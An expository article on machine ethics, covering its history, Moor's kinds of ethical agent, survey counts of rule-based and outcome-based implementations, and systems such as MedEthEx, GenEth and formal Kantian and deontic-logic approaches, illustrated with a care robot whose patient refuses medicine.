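# How machine ethics has been implemented, and why most systems rely on rules or outcomes

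## What machine ethics is and what counts as an implementation

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines take moral considerations into account when they judge or act. Its researchers, most of them computer scientists and philosophers, write programs that take a description of a situation and work out which of the available actions is morally acceptable, or best. Some of these programs control robots, while others only advise people, such as doctors. Most of the systems designed since the 1990s either check actions against moral rules or compare the outcomes the actions would lead to. These two approaches leave out much of moral philosophy. One possible explanation for why they are so common is that rules and outcomes suit computers, at least as Alan Turing modelled them mathematically in 1936.

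Machine ethics goes by several names. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) treats machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics as equivalent terms. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) uses "artificial morality" for the engineering and "machine ethics" for the philosophical questions that the engineering raises. Work on actual systems usually uses "machine ethics" for both. Computer ethics is a separate subject concerned with what people do with their computers, including a hospital's duty to guard patient records. Machine ethics deals with questions such as whether a care robot should alert the family when an old man has not moved for some hours.

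Allen and colleagues argued that asking engineers to be careful is not enough, because even careful engineers often cannot foresee what their systems will do. Hundreds of people contribute parts to a complex machine, and perhaps none of them understands how the whole will respond to a new input. For example, when Colin Allen, a philosopher, drove from Texas to California, his credit card company's computer blocked his card because he had tried to buy fuel almost 2,000 miles from home. Nobody at the company had decided to refuse him fuel. This did little harm, but an automated system could refuse someone an operation in the same way.

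### How the field formed

The best-known proposal for a moral machine is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which appeared in a 1942 short story. In order of priority, they forbid a robot to harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, require it to obey orders, and require it to protect itself. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes how Asimov drew his plots from the laws' failures, which involve conflicts between the laws, contradictory orders and robots that know too little about human motives. Roger Clarke, who reviewed the stories for engineers in the 1990s, suggested that an engineer might well conclude from them that rules are a poor way to design a moral robot.

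Actual programs came later, and the early ones were largely unconnected. At a workshop in Florida in May 1991, the computer scientist James Gips presented *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), which went through the main theories of ethics and considered what a robot would need to follow each. Gips had heard of only one working system, which Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford had built using psychological research into ethics. They described it at the same workshop as "A Conscience for Pinocchio". A year later the philosopher Peter Danielson published a book on "virtuous robots for virtual games", part of a line of work in which simulated agents evolve and researchers watch whether cooperation and other social values emerge.

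In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser coined the phrase "artificial moral agent" for software that responds to moral considerations. They also proposed a test in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, with all identifying clues removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. The three acknowledged that people often behave badly, so a machine that passes for human may not be good enough.

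The organised field owes most to Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, who presented "Towards Machine Ethics" with Chris Armen in 2004, when colleagues still regarded the subject as science fiction. In a later interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson gave the three claims that the project set out to support: autonomous systems raise ethical concerns long before anyone perfects them, ethics can be represented and computed, and ethical principles can guide what such systems do. Susan Anderson added the hope that the work would make ethics itself clearer. Gips had expressed the same hope in 1991, having noticed that ethical systems that fill whole books often lack the detail a programmer needs.

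In autumn 2005, Anderson, Anderson and Armen chaired a symposium on machine ethics for the AAAI, the main American artificial intelligence research association. Anderson and Anderson, in *Robot Be Good* (2010), call it the first international symposium on the subject. Its table of contents (AAAI, 2005) includes most of the methods the field has used since. It lists a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, an effort to mechanise deontic logic (a formal logic with symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition), a comparison of two computational models of ethical reasoning, and a paper on whether moral thinking needs general principles at all.

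Two books then shaped the field: *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, and *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection edited by the Andersons. The work was more philosophy than engineering. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, a 2009 article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, described the work to date as largely philosophical reflection with a few experiments.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

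A thermostat and a judge both affect people's welfare, but only the judge thinks about it. The philosopher James Moor introduced the standard classification of the steps between them in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and explained it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

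An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine gives out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near. Their designers thought about honesty and safety and built in the right behavior, but the machines themselves don't represent either concept. There are also bad implicit agents, such as a computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

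An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting *from* ethics, not merely in accordance with it, borrowing Kant's distinction between acting from duty and happening to do what duty requires.

A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

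Machine ethics aims to build explicit ethical agents. Moor thought full agents were too ambitious a goal, since they might never exist, and implicit agents too modest. Wallach's work gives a practical reason to go beyond implicit agents. An implicit agent is enough when designers can list every situation a machine will meet and program the right response to each. As machines act more independently in more varied places, designers can no longer anticipate every situation, and the machine has to assess each one itself.

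Moor used chess to answer the worry that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics. A chess program plays well if it receives the right information and processes it well, whether or not it is conscious. The comparison is weaker than he wanted because chess has a fixed test of success, but, as Allen and colleagues pointed out, there is no agreed specification of moral behaviour. Moor suggested judging a robot mainly by the justifications it can give, because people so often disagree about the verdicts. He thought the most serious problem was that ethics depends on a great deal of common-sense knowledge, which the computers of 2009 lacked.

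Later writers have found the scheme useful but loose. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines "agent", and Misselhorn doubts that a watch or a cash machine is one. Wallach and Allen replace the scheme with two scales, one for how independently a machine acts and one for how sensitive it is to moral considerations. An autopilot is high on independence and low on sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, deals with moral considerations but does nothing on its own. Many systems in the literature on "moral machines" resemble MedEthEx far more than they resemble a robot.

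### The boundary of an implementation

An implementation is a working system, or a design detailed enough to program, whose main purpose is moral judgement or conduct. This definition is close to the one Tolmeijer and colleagues used in the most systematic survey of the field. They included a publication if it built a system, described one in enough detail for someone else to build, or provided a language for coding ethical cases. The system also had to respond explicitly to ethical variables and have ethical behaviour as its main focus. They excluded purely theoretical papers, models of human moral judgement without a description a programmer could use, and simulations in which researchers only observe ethics emerging. That left 49 papers describing 48 machines.

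These choices affect which systems are counted. Danielson's evolving game-players would probably be excluded, and so would a self-driving car with careful safety engineering, since ethics is not the car's main purpose. A general-purpose chatbot that declines harmful requests would be a doubtful case for the same reason.

*Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) requires very little moral reasoning from the machine itself. Its agents need only behave in a way that people would consider ethical in a human being. The designer chooses the rules, or the measure of a good result, and the agent complies without understanding why. Bench-Capon concedes that such an agent embodies only a thin version of any ethical theory; Kant did not have in mind a machine that follows rules somebody else chose. The agent can still count as explicit in the survey's sense if its moral premises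 appear in its program or its reasoning, where a reader could find them.

### Four families of moral theory

*Rule-based*, or deontological, systems judge an action by whether it fits stated duties, permissions or prohibitions. Their philosophical sources range from the Ten Commandments to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Gips thought the most promising basis for a program was a list of ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Such rules can conflict, as when keeping a promise would cause somebody pain. A common reply comes from W. D. Ross, who in 1930 treated duties as *prima facie*, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. This leaves open how to tell which duty is weightier.

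*Outcome-based*, or consequentialist, systems predict what each action would lead to and prefer the best result. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the classic version, counts the pleasure and pain of everyone affected and gives each person equal weight. Other versions change what counts as good, or give more weight to those who are badly off. One objection is that nobody can trace all the effects of an action. Bench-Capon considers this a misreading, because Bentham offered a standard for judging actions and did not expect people to run the calculation before every choice. This defence works for people but helps programmers less, because a program needs a procedure for choosing. Programs usually weight the likely outcomes by their probability instead of tracing every effect.

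In virtue ethics, Plato, Aristotle and their successors asked what sort of person to be, and expected right action to follow from wisdom, courage, temperance and justice. Aristotle thought people acquire the moral virtues by practice, becoming just by doing just things. A virtuous person also recognises many kinds of reason for acting and has the practical wisdom to handle them together. Gips noticed that modern writers often turn the virtues into rules, so that "be courageous" becomes "act courageously". This makes the virtues easier to program but removes much of what was distinctive about them.

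Particularism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, is the view that no general principle settles what is right, so each case needs judging in its own context. For Ross, breaking a promise always counts against an action, even when something else outweighs it. Particularists go further than Ross and hold that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. For example, giving somebody pleasure usually counts in an action's favour, but hardly when that person is a torturer enjoying the torture.

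### Written in or learned

Choosing a theory does not settle how the moral content gets into the machine. The field's standard terms for the ways of doing this come from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). In a *top-down* approach, the designers write the moral content in. In a *bottom-up* approach, the system acquires it from examples, rewards, experience or simulated evolution. A *mixed* approach, which they called hybrid, uses both.

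The designer of a top-down system must decide whose morality to encode, and then resolve conflicts between rules or calculate consequences. According to Wallach, bottom-up systems learn slowly, and it is unclear what goal they should have. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen described human moral agency as a hybrid whose parts often work on different time scales. He said people ask some questions before acting and return to others afterwards, hoping to respond better next time. He thought then that machines with this hybrid design were a long way off.

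Early writers on machine ethics sometimes confused top-down with rule-based. *The Challenge of Moral Machines* groups utilitarianism, Kant's imperative and Asimov's laws as "rule-based" theories, although utilitarianism judges by outcomes. All three are top-down in the sense that a designer could write them into a system. Tolmeijer and colleagues criticise earlier classifications for mixing technique with theory, and they classify systems by each separately.

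A programmer can type in the rule "do not deceive", or a program can infer it from cases that people have marked as right or wrong. Either way, the system judges actions by a rule. In a system that judges by outcomes, a designer can likewise fix how much each kind of harm matters, or a program can estimate it from people's choices. The Andersons combine the two approaches by starting from a set of *prima facie* duties and having the program extract, from cases on which ethicists agree, a principle for deciding which duty takes priority. Virtue ethics can also be implemented either way, as written instructions or, closer to Aristotle, as habits that a system forms through training.

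The independence has limits. Particularism provides no principles to encode, so a particularist system more or less has to work from cases. A network trained on thousands of human verdicts may not follow any identifiable theory.

### A constructed case

Examples in this literature are often set in elder care. Misselhorn mentions the question of how insistently a care system should remind someone to take medicine, and Yale Scientific explains Wallach's ideas with a robot whose patient refuses medication. The case below is similar, and its robot, patient and figures are invented.

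A care robot brings a patient a dose of medicine. The patient is competent, meaning able to understand the decision and to make it, and refuses the dose. The robot can do one of two things:

- It can accept the refusal. There is then a 20% chance that the patient suffers serious harm.
- It can call a nurse. The chance of serious harm falls to 5%, but the call overrides the patient's choice.

A program would receive all this as a *case description*, a coded list of the facts, the options and the features that matter morally. Here the facts are the patient's competence and refusal, the options are accepting and calling, and the features are the risk of harm and the overriding of the patient's choice.

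## How many implementations use rules and how many use outcomes

The best evidence on which moral theories designers have chosen comes from Tolmeijer and colleagues, who sorted 49 papers by the theory behind each system. Rules were the most common choice, followed by combinations of theories and then by outcomes. About half of the systems use only rules or only outcomes, and at least 70% use at least one of the two, alone or in combination.

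### Finding and classifying the systems

The team searched eight databases of scientific papers, with no limit on publication date. Their query combined the word "implementation" with any of seven names for the field, including "machine ethics", "computational ethics" and "robot ethics". To find these names, they added each new one they came across to the query and searched again until no more appeared. The search returned 706 results, probably with some duplicates, and about two thirds came from Scopus and Springer Link. Of the 706, 37 met the inclusion criteria.

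The team then searched by hand through related work and other publications by the same first authors. They did the same for 29 promising papers that had failed at least one criterion. They repeated the process for each new paper until they found no more that qualified, which brought the total to 49. The papers date from 1994 to 2018. The team excluded books and theses, and where an author had written several papers about similar systems, they kept only the most comprehensive one.

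Classifying the systems by moral theory was harder, because different theories can look alike when implemented. For example, a designer might choose a set of rules because following them maximises well-being in the long run, and the resulting program could behave exactly like one that follows Kantian duties. Tolmeijer and colleagues separated such cases by asking what ultimately makes the rules right. The problem seldom arose, because nearly all the outcome-based systems they found evaluate individual actions rather than general rules.

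Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged which theory each system used. The team first tested its categories on a random third of the papers and rewrote any category that led to inconsistent answers. The three assessors then classified all the papers over several rounds, discussing their disagreements, and could not agree on four papers. The team did not report how often the assessors agreed before these discussions, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on who did the judging.

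The team sent a draft to 45 authors whose work it had classified, and 18 replied. Six accepted the classification, and 12 suggested changes or additional citations, most of them minor. The team changed six details across four papers. This gives some reassurance that the labels are reasonable, though most authors did not reply.

### The counts

The table has 50 entries for 49 papers because Anderson, Anderson and Armen described two systems in their 2004 paper. One, called Jeremy, applies Bentham's utilitarianism. The other, W.D., applies the *prima facie* duties of W. D. Ross.

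| Moral theory | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 15 | 30% |
| Outcomes only | 9 | 18% |
| Particularism only | 2 | 4% |
| Virtue ethics only | 0 | 0% |
| Combined | 12 | 24% |
| Configurable | 4 | 8% |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 16% |
| Total | 50 | 100% |

"Configurable" means that the designers built a framework and left the choice of theory to its users. The team labelled a paper "ambiguous" if the assessors disagreed about it, if it gave too little detail, or if it drew on ideas from outside moral philosophy. The assessors disagreed about four of the papers with this label, so the other four presumably got it for one of the other reasons.

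Of all the entries, 24 (48%) use only rules or only outcomes. Another 12 combine approaches. In six of these, rules take priority over outcomes, and in one, outcomes take priority over rules. The other five set no order of priority. Four of them include outcomes, and two of those four also include rules. The fifth, a design by Howard and Muntean, combines particularism with virtue ethics and uses neither rules nor outcomes. Adding the other 11 combined systems gives 35 entries (70%) that use rules, outcomes or both.

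Including the four configurable frameworks brings the total to 39. This count is generous, because a framework can allow rules without using them. Bonnemains and colleagues worked out both a rule-based and an outcome-based version of theirs, whereas Cointe and colleagues offered a method of judgement that could accommodate many theories.

Without the eight ambiguous entries, 42 remain, and only three of these use neither rules nor outcomes. They are the design by Howard and Muntean, a neural network by Guarini that judges new cases after training on old ones, and Truth-Teller, a program by Ashley and McLaren that compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

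Excluding the ambiguous entries may understate how common rules and outcomes are. For example, Arkoudas and colleagues used a deontic logic with a utility function, and Madl and Franklin proposed Kantian principles as a check on a care robot's decisions. The share using rules or outcomes is between 70% and 94%, depending on how one treats the ambiguous and configurable entries.

Counting the combined systems, 24 entries use rules and 20 use outcomes. Nine use both. Researchers had argued since at least 2005 that no single theory would be enough for a moral machine, but Tolmeijer and colleagues found fewer combined systems than they expected and no evidence that the number was growing.

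Virtue ethics is rare. Besides Howard and Muntean's design, it appears in two of the configurable frameworks. Ganascia modelled Aristotle's ethics alongside Kant's. Thornton and colleagues used virtue ethics in automated driving to give vehicles different roles, so that a traffic offence by an ambulance counts for less than the same offence by a taxi.

### Logic, learning and other techniques

The team also recorded which computing techniques each system uses. Programmers call any program made up of if-then instructions "rule-based", whatever the instructions are about, so a program can be rule-based in this sense and still judge by outcomes. One by Dennis and colleagues does this by picking the action that harms the fewest people.

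About two thirds of the entries use some form of logic, the most common technique, and 19 use nothing else. Only five, or 10%, rely purely on learning, either with neural networks or with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. Most entries (30) take a top-down approach, in which the designers supply the moral content, and about a quarter take a mixed one.

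The choice of theory and the choice of technique tend to go together:

- Eleven of the 15 rule-based entries use logic.
- Only two of the nine outcome-based entries use logic. Five use optimisation, which gives each action a value according to a formula and selects the highest.
- None of the three entries that avoid both rules and outcomes uses logic. Two are neural networks, and Truth-Teller works by comparing a new case with stored ones.

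These numbers are small, and they do not show whether designers choose the theory or the technique first. They do suggest that a field working mainly with logic would have had few ways to build systems based on precedent or character. Some combinations of theory and technique were missing, such as a purely rule-based system built by learning alone.

Most of the systems also needed a person to write the case description, since only 27% could process their input automatically. In the example of the refused medicine, that person would make much of the moral judgement beforehand by deciding that the patient is competent and that calling a nurse overrides his choice.

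Few of the papers included any code, so many of the 50 entries are only designs. Other researchers could run and examine far fewer than 50 systems.

### How the designers tested their systems

Tolmeijer and colleagues report that over half of the entries have no evaluation or only an informal one, but their detailed table shows exactly half (25 of 50). An informal evaluation is usually a walk through one or more example scenarios, or a remark that the results looked reasonable.

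The rest used a test, a formal proof or both. A test compares the system's answers with some outside standard, and each of the available standards has problems:

- Ordinary people's opinions differ between cultures, and a majority can be wrong. Most people once accepted slavery.
- Experts in ethics disagree with each other on basic questions.
- The law does not cover most everyday conduct. Lying is usually legal, but few people would want a care robot that lied to them.

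A formal proof shows that a system always keeps to its specification. It cannot show that the specification is morally right.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes another common method, which is to give the system a well-known dilemma and count a particular resolution as a success. Nallur considers objective validation of these systems an unsolved problem. Tolmeijer and colleagues likewise found no shared benchmarks and no agreement on the correct outputs.

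The counts show which theories designers tried, but they are almost no help in judging which ones work. Nobody has compared the systems on the same cases, so the 15 rule-based entries are not evidence that rules produce better moral decisions than the alternatives.

### Later surveys

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers the field again, including work up to 2024. Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative overview rather than a complete one, and they gave no shares for the different theories. Their table of example papers lists about 20 works under rules, eight under outcomes and seven under virtue ethics. These figures don't show each theory's share of the field, partly because some works appear under more than one heading. In the text, Zhong and colleagues call the outcome-based approach perhaps the most popular in the field, although their table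 lists more works under rules.

Their list is more useful for showing what has changed. Six of the seven works under virtue ethics date from 2019 or later, after the newest paper in the 2020 survey, and Zhong and colleagues describe a recent rise in attempts to build virtuous agents. The seventh is the 2017 driving framework by Thornton and colleagues. Only four of the seven appear under virtue ethics alone, and one of the others is a set of test questions for language models, so not all seven are pure virtue systems. Even so, the finding that nobody had built a pure virtue system describes only the period up to 2018.

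For the years since then, Krah and Tröschel (2026), in *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*, offer an updated survey of implementations.

### How much depends on labels and search terms

Surveys sometimes put the same system in different categories. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a humanoid robot to follow Asimov's three laws. Before acting, the robot predicts the result of each possible action, and it treats breaking a law as a bad result. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified the robot as outcome-based, but Zhong and colleagues classified it as rule-based. Nallur describes Asimov's laws themselves as consequentialist. Both classifications are defensible, since the laws are rules and the robot follows them by comparing outcomes.

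Disagreements like this one affect the split between 15 rule-based and nine outcome-based entries, but not the combined figure of 35, which would change only if a system moved out of both categories. The one candidate in the survey is a model of moral reasoning by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, which the team classed as outcome-based while noting that some people see it as virtue ethics. Reclassifying it would reduce the combined figure to 34. The finding that most systems use rules or outcomes is therefore much more secure than the finding that rules are more common than outcomes.

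The 50 entries are also not all independent. Four of the 15 rule-based ones come from the Andersons' group, and three of the nine outcome-based ones describe nearly the same experiment, in which a robot tries to stop another robot, standing in for a person, from walking into a hole or other danger. Counting each of these two sets as one entry would leave 45 entries. Two thirds of them (30) would still use rules or outcomes at least in part, including 19 that use only rules or only outcomes.

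The inclusion criteria probably matter more. Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that these limited the survey to theories programmed directly into a machine. A rule or a utility in a program is much easier to recognise than good conduct that comes from training or simulated evolution. The criteria may therefore explain some of the shortage of alternatives to rules and outcomes, but the survey gives no way of measuring how much.

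The search terms had a similar effect, because they found only work that used one of the field's own names. Research on value alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, deals with many of the same problems. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that most of the rule-based papers in that literature are theoretical analyses, not implementations. A survey that searched for "value alignment" might well have found rules much less common among working systems.

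## Moral rules as a program applies them

A program stores a moral rule as a condition on the case description and a verdict on an option. For a care robot whose patient refuses a dose of medicine, one such rule is "if the patient is competent and refuses, the robot must not override the refusal". The program finds both facts in the case description and rules out calling a nurse.

A rule that a robot must accept a refusal takes a few lines of code. Suppose the robot also has a second rule, "if the robot can reduce a risk of serious harm, it must do so", and accepting the refusal would break it. The robot then has no permitted option. Each rule works as its designer intended, but neither refers to the other, so the robot also needs a priority order that the rules don't supply.

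Michael and Susan Anderson wrote programs that learn the order of priority among moral rules from the verdicts of ethicists. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues wrote the order by hand and proved that their program follows it. The philosopher Thomas Powers considered testing each action for consistency, as Kant did, which might remove the need for a list of rules.

### Learning which duty wins

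The Andersons' program W.D. used the seven *prima facie* duties that Ross proposed: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement. Ross left conflicts between these duties to intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen objected that people could then justify whatever they liked by ranking the convenient duty highest. They built MedEthEx to learn a procedure for settling conflicts.

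MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. A person scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest possible satisfaction.

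The scores for autonomy depend on why the patient refuses. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, while trying again always scores −1. A fully autonomous decision must be based on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be free enough from outside pressures, such as lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

In the first case the team coded, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for nonmaleficence, +2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the same duties. The ethicists whose judgements the team followed held that the health care worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's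 own body. Subtracting the scores of the wrong option from those of the right one gives −4, −4 and +3.

The team trained the program on this case and three others, together with reversed copies of all four as examples of wrong answers. The last three columns of the table give the differences.

| Patient's refusal | Right option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
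| Relief of mild symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, because he denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Surgery for a facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Adding up the scores with a fixed positive weight for each duty, the obvious way to combine them, cannot give the right answer for every case in the table. To get the chemotherapy case right, the weights of nonmaleficence and beneficence must together exceed the weight of autonomy. To get the antibiotic case right, three times the weight of autonomy must exceed four times the other two weights together. The second condition makes autonomy outweigh the other two duties combined, which contradicts the first.

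MedEthEx therefore uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. It looks for conditions that cover all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It found four conditions, each of which sets a minimum difference in score for every duty. One option is preferable to another if it meets any of the four. For example, an option meets the third condition if it scores at least 1 better than the other on nonmaleficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy, whatever its score on beneficence.

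The worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. The worker should accept every other refusal, including every fully autonomous one.

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and Anderson and colleagues reported that this principle also covers the 14 that the program had not seen. This shows less generalisation than it suggests, because 12 of the 14 follow from a training case by simple comparison. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient will probably die, the worker should also accept one when less is at stake. The program had to generalise beyond such comparisons only for the two cases in which a refusal that is not fully autonomous risks harm but does not deprive the patient of any other benefit.

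The Andersons then used the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and, if they have not, decides whether to try again or tell an overseer. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the hours until that harm would occur, and the same details for the benefit that would be lost. As the hours pass, the program adjusts the scores until the principle favours a reminder and, if the patient ignores it, telling the overseer. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

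The care robot's choice is almost the same as EthEl's, but the learned principle cannot settle it because the case description leaves out whether the patient's refusal is *fully autonomous*. The description does record that he is competent, but so is every patient in MedEthEx. Under the principle, if he understands the risk and refuses freely, the robot should accept his refusal, however serious the harm. If he refuses because of a false rumour, the robot should call the nurse, provided that whoever codes the case counts a 20% chance of serious harm as a violation of nonmaleficence.

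### From one dilemma to many

MedEthEx started with its duties already chosen. Its successor, GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014) presented as a general tool, starts with none. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, listing the relevant features of each option and marking the better option. GenEth infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the better option and a duty to minimise any feature present in the worse one.

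If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the coding has missed a difference. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or widen a scale. In the pair's main example, an automated system decides whether to take control of a car from its driver. The example starts with three features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A case in which the driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital adds two more, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people.

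The principle for the car was derived from six cases and has five alternative conditions. Anderson and Anderson noted that so few cases could not cover everything such a system would meet. The published principle also contradicts itself on some new cases. One condition favours any option that does better at staying in lane, and another favours any option that does better at preventing harm to people. If somebody is standing in the road and the system could swerve out of its lane to avoid them, the first condition favours not taking control and the second favours taking it. More training cases would probably remove this fault, but the method guarantees consistency only on the cases used in training.

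The Andersons tested GenEth's principles in four domains: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On every question, most of them agreed with the program.

The test was easier than these figures suggest. One of the five ethicists was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. A match on those shows that other ethicists share the project's judgements, but not that the program can handle new cases. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refused treatment, the domain closest to the care robot's.

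### Kant's test as a consistency check

A principle learned from ethicists covers only matters on which ethicists agree. Kant's universal-law test, however, seems not to need ethicists' verdicts. It tests a *maxim*, a statement of what someone intends to do and for what purpose. The person imagines a world in which everyone acts on the maxim and asks whether they could will that world without contradiction.

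Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could apply Kant's theory as a consistency test. If universalising a maxim produces a contradiction, the action is forbidden. If universalising the maxim of *not* acting produces one, the action is obligatory. All other actions are permissible. Computers are good at finding contradictions, so Kant's theory looked like a promising basis for a program.

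Powers also saw that the bare consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. A world in which everyone murders for money is horrible but not logically inconsistent, so the test permits murder. Powers suggested adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) compared mere consistency with two richer versions of the test. One adds commonsense reasoning, and the other checks whether a new maxim fits those the machine has already accepted. In the second version, the verdict on a maxim could depend on which maxims the machine happened to accept first.

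The bare test is also only part of Kant's. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains that, for Kant, universalised maxims can produce contradictions in two ways: some cannot be thought of as universal laws, and others can be, but nobody could consistently will them. Korsgaard and others favour a practical reading of "contradiction", on which a maxim fails if the action would stop achieving its purpose once everyone with that purpose did the same.

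Two recent formal versions of Kant's test use this practical reading. In *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Singh used about 100 lines of code to add the test to an existing deontic logic in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs. An automatic search for counterexamples showed that the test does not already follow from the logic and that adding it does not make the logic inconsistent. Given an assumption about trust between people, the system can prove that lying is wrong and joking is not, since a lie achieves its purpose only if somebody believes it.

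Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sets out a fuller version with proofs worked by hand. One concerns Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it on a false promise to repay:

1. Karli's maxim is "I will make a false promise to repay in order to get money to travel".
2. The universal version is that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody.
3. Karli knows three things about the world. At least one other person wants money to travel, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
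4. In the universal version, therefore, somebody makes a false promise, lenders believe nobody, and promising brings in no money.
5. By acting on the maxim, Karli treats a false promise as a way to get money. Karli would have to will both that it works and that it does not, so the maxim is forbidden.

The same method forbids killing a rival for a job, because if everyone did this, the killer could not hold the job securely. It permits a surgeon to cut into a willing patient, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon operated. A plain rule against harm would need an exception for surgery.

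The verdict depends heavily on the facts in step 3, and the third one is false. Lenders still believe promises even though some people break them. Olson acknowledges this and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. The verdict also depends on the wording of the maxim. If Karli's maxim for the murder were to "destroy a collection of cells", the test might permit it. Choosing the right description probably takes the moral judgement that the test was supposed to replace.

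The practical reading can also forbid harmless acts. Someone may plan to visit a museum at nine in the morning because it is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty museum did the same, it would not be empty. The maxim therefore fails, although nobody thinks the visit is wrong.

One maxim for the care robot is "I will call a nurse when a patient refuses medicine, in order to protect the patient from harm". If every carer did this, some patients might start hiding their pills instead of refusing openly, and calling would then protect fewer of them. The designer would have to predict how patients would react to decide whether the maxim passes. The maxim of accepting refusals in order to respect patients' choices seems to pass whatever the prediction. If both pass, the robot may do either and has no reason to choose one over the other.

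### Proving that a program keeps its rules

Formal verification researchers take the moral content as given and try to prove that a machine obeys it. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello argued that designers should be able to prove that a robot takes only permissible actions and that, apart from ties and conflicts, it performs every obligatory one. They worked with deontic logic, which a computer can use to derive obligations one line at a time. A derivation in this style for the care robot might run as follows:

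1. The patient is competent and refuses the dose. (case description)
2. If a competent patient refuses, the robot ought not to override the refusal. (rule)
3. The robot ought not to override the refusal. (from 1 and 2)
4. Calling the nurse overrides the refusal. (case description)
5. The robot ought not to call the nurse. (from 3 and 4)

Anyone can check each step, and the proof doubles as an explanation of the decision. Adding the other rule gives a second derivation:

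6. The patient is at risk of serious harm, and only calling the nurse would reduce the risk. (case description)
7. If a patient is at risk of serious harm, the robot ought to reduce the risk. (rule)
8. The robot ought to call the nurse. (from 6 and 7)

In standard deontic logic, nobody can be obliged to do something and also obliged not to do it, so lines 5 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove that the robot ought to force the medicine down the patient's throat.

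The designer can remove the contradiction by restricting line 7 to patients who have not competently refused. Line 8 then no longer follows, and the robot accepts the refusal. Restricting line 2 to refusals that carry no serious risk removes the contradiction equally well, but then the robot calls. The designer can tell from the contradiction that a priority is missing, but the logic does not determine which one to choose.

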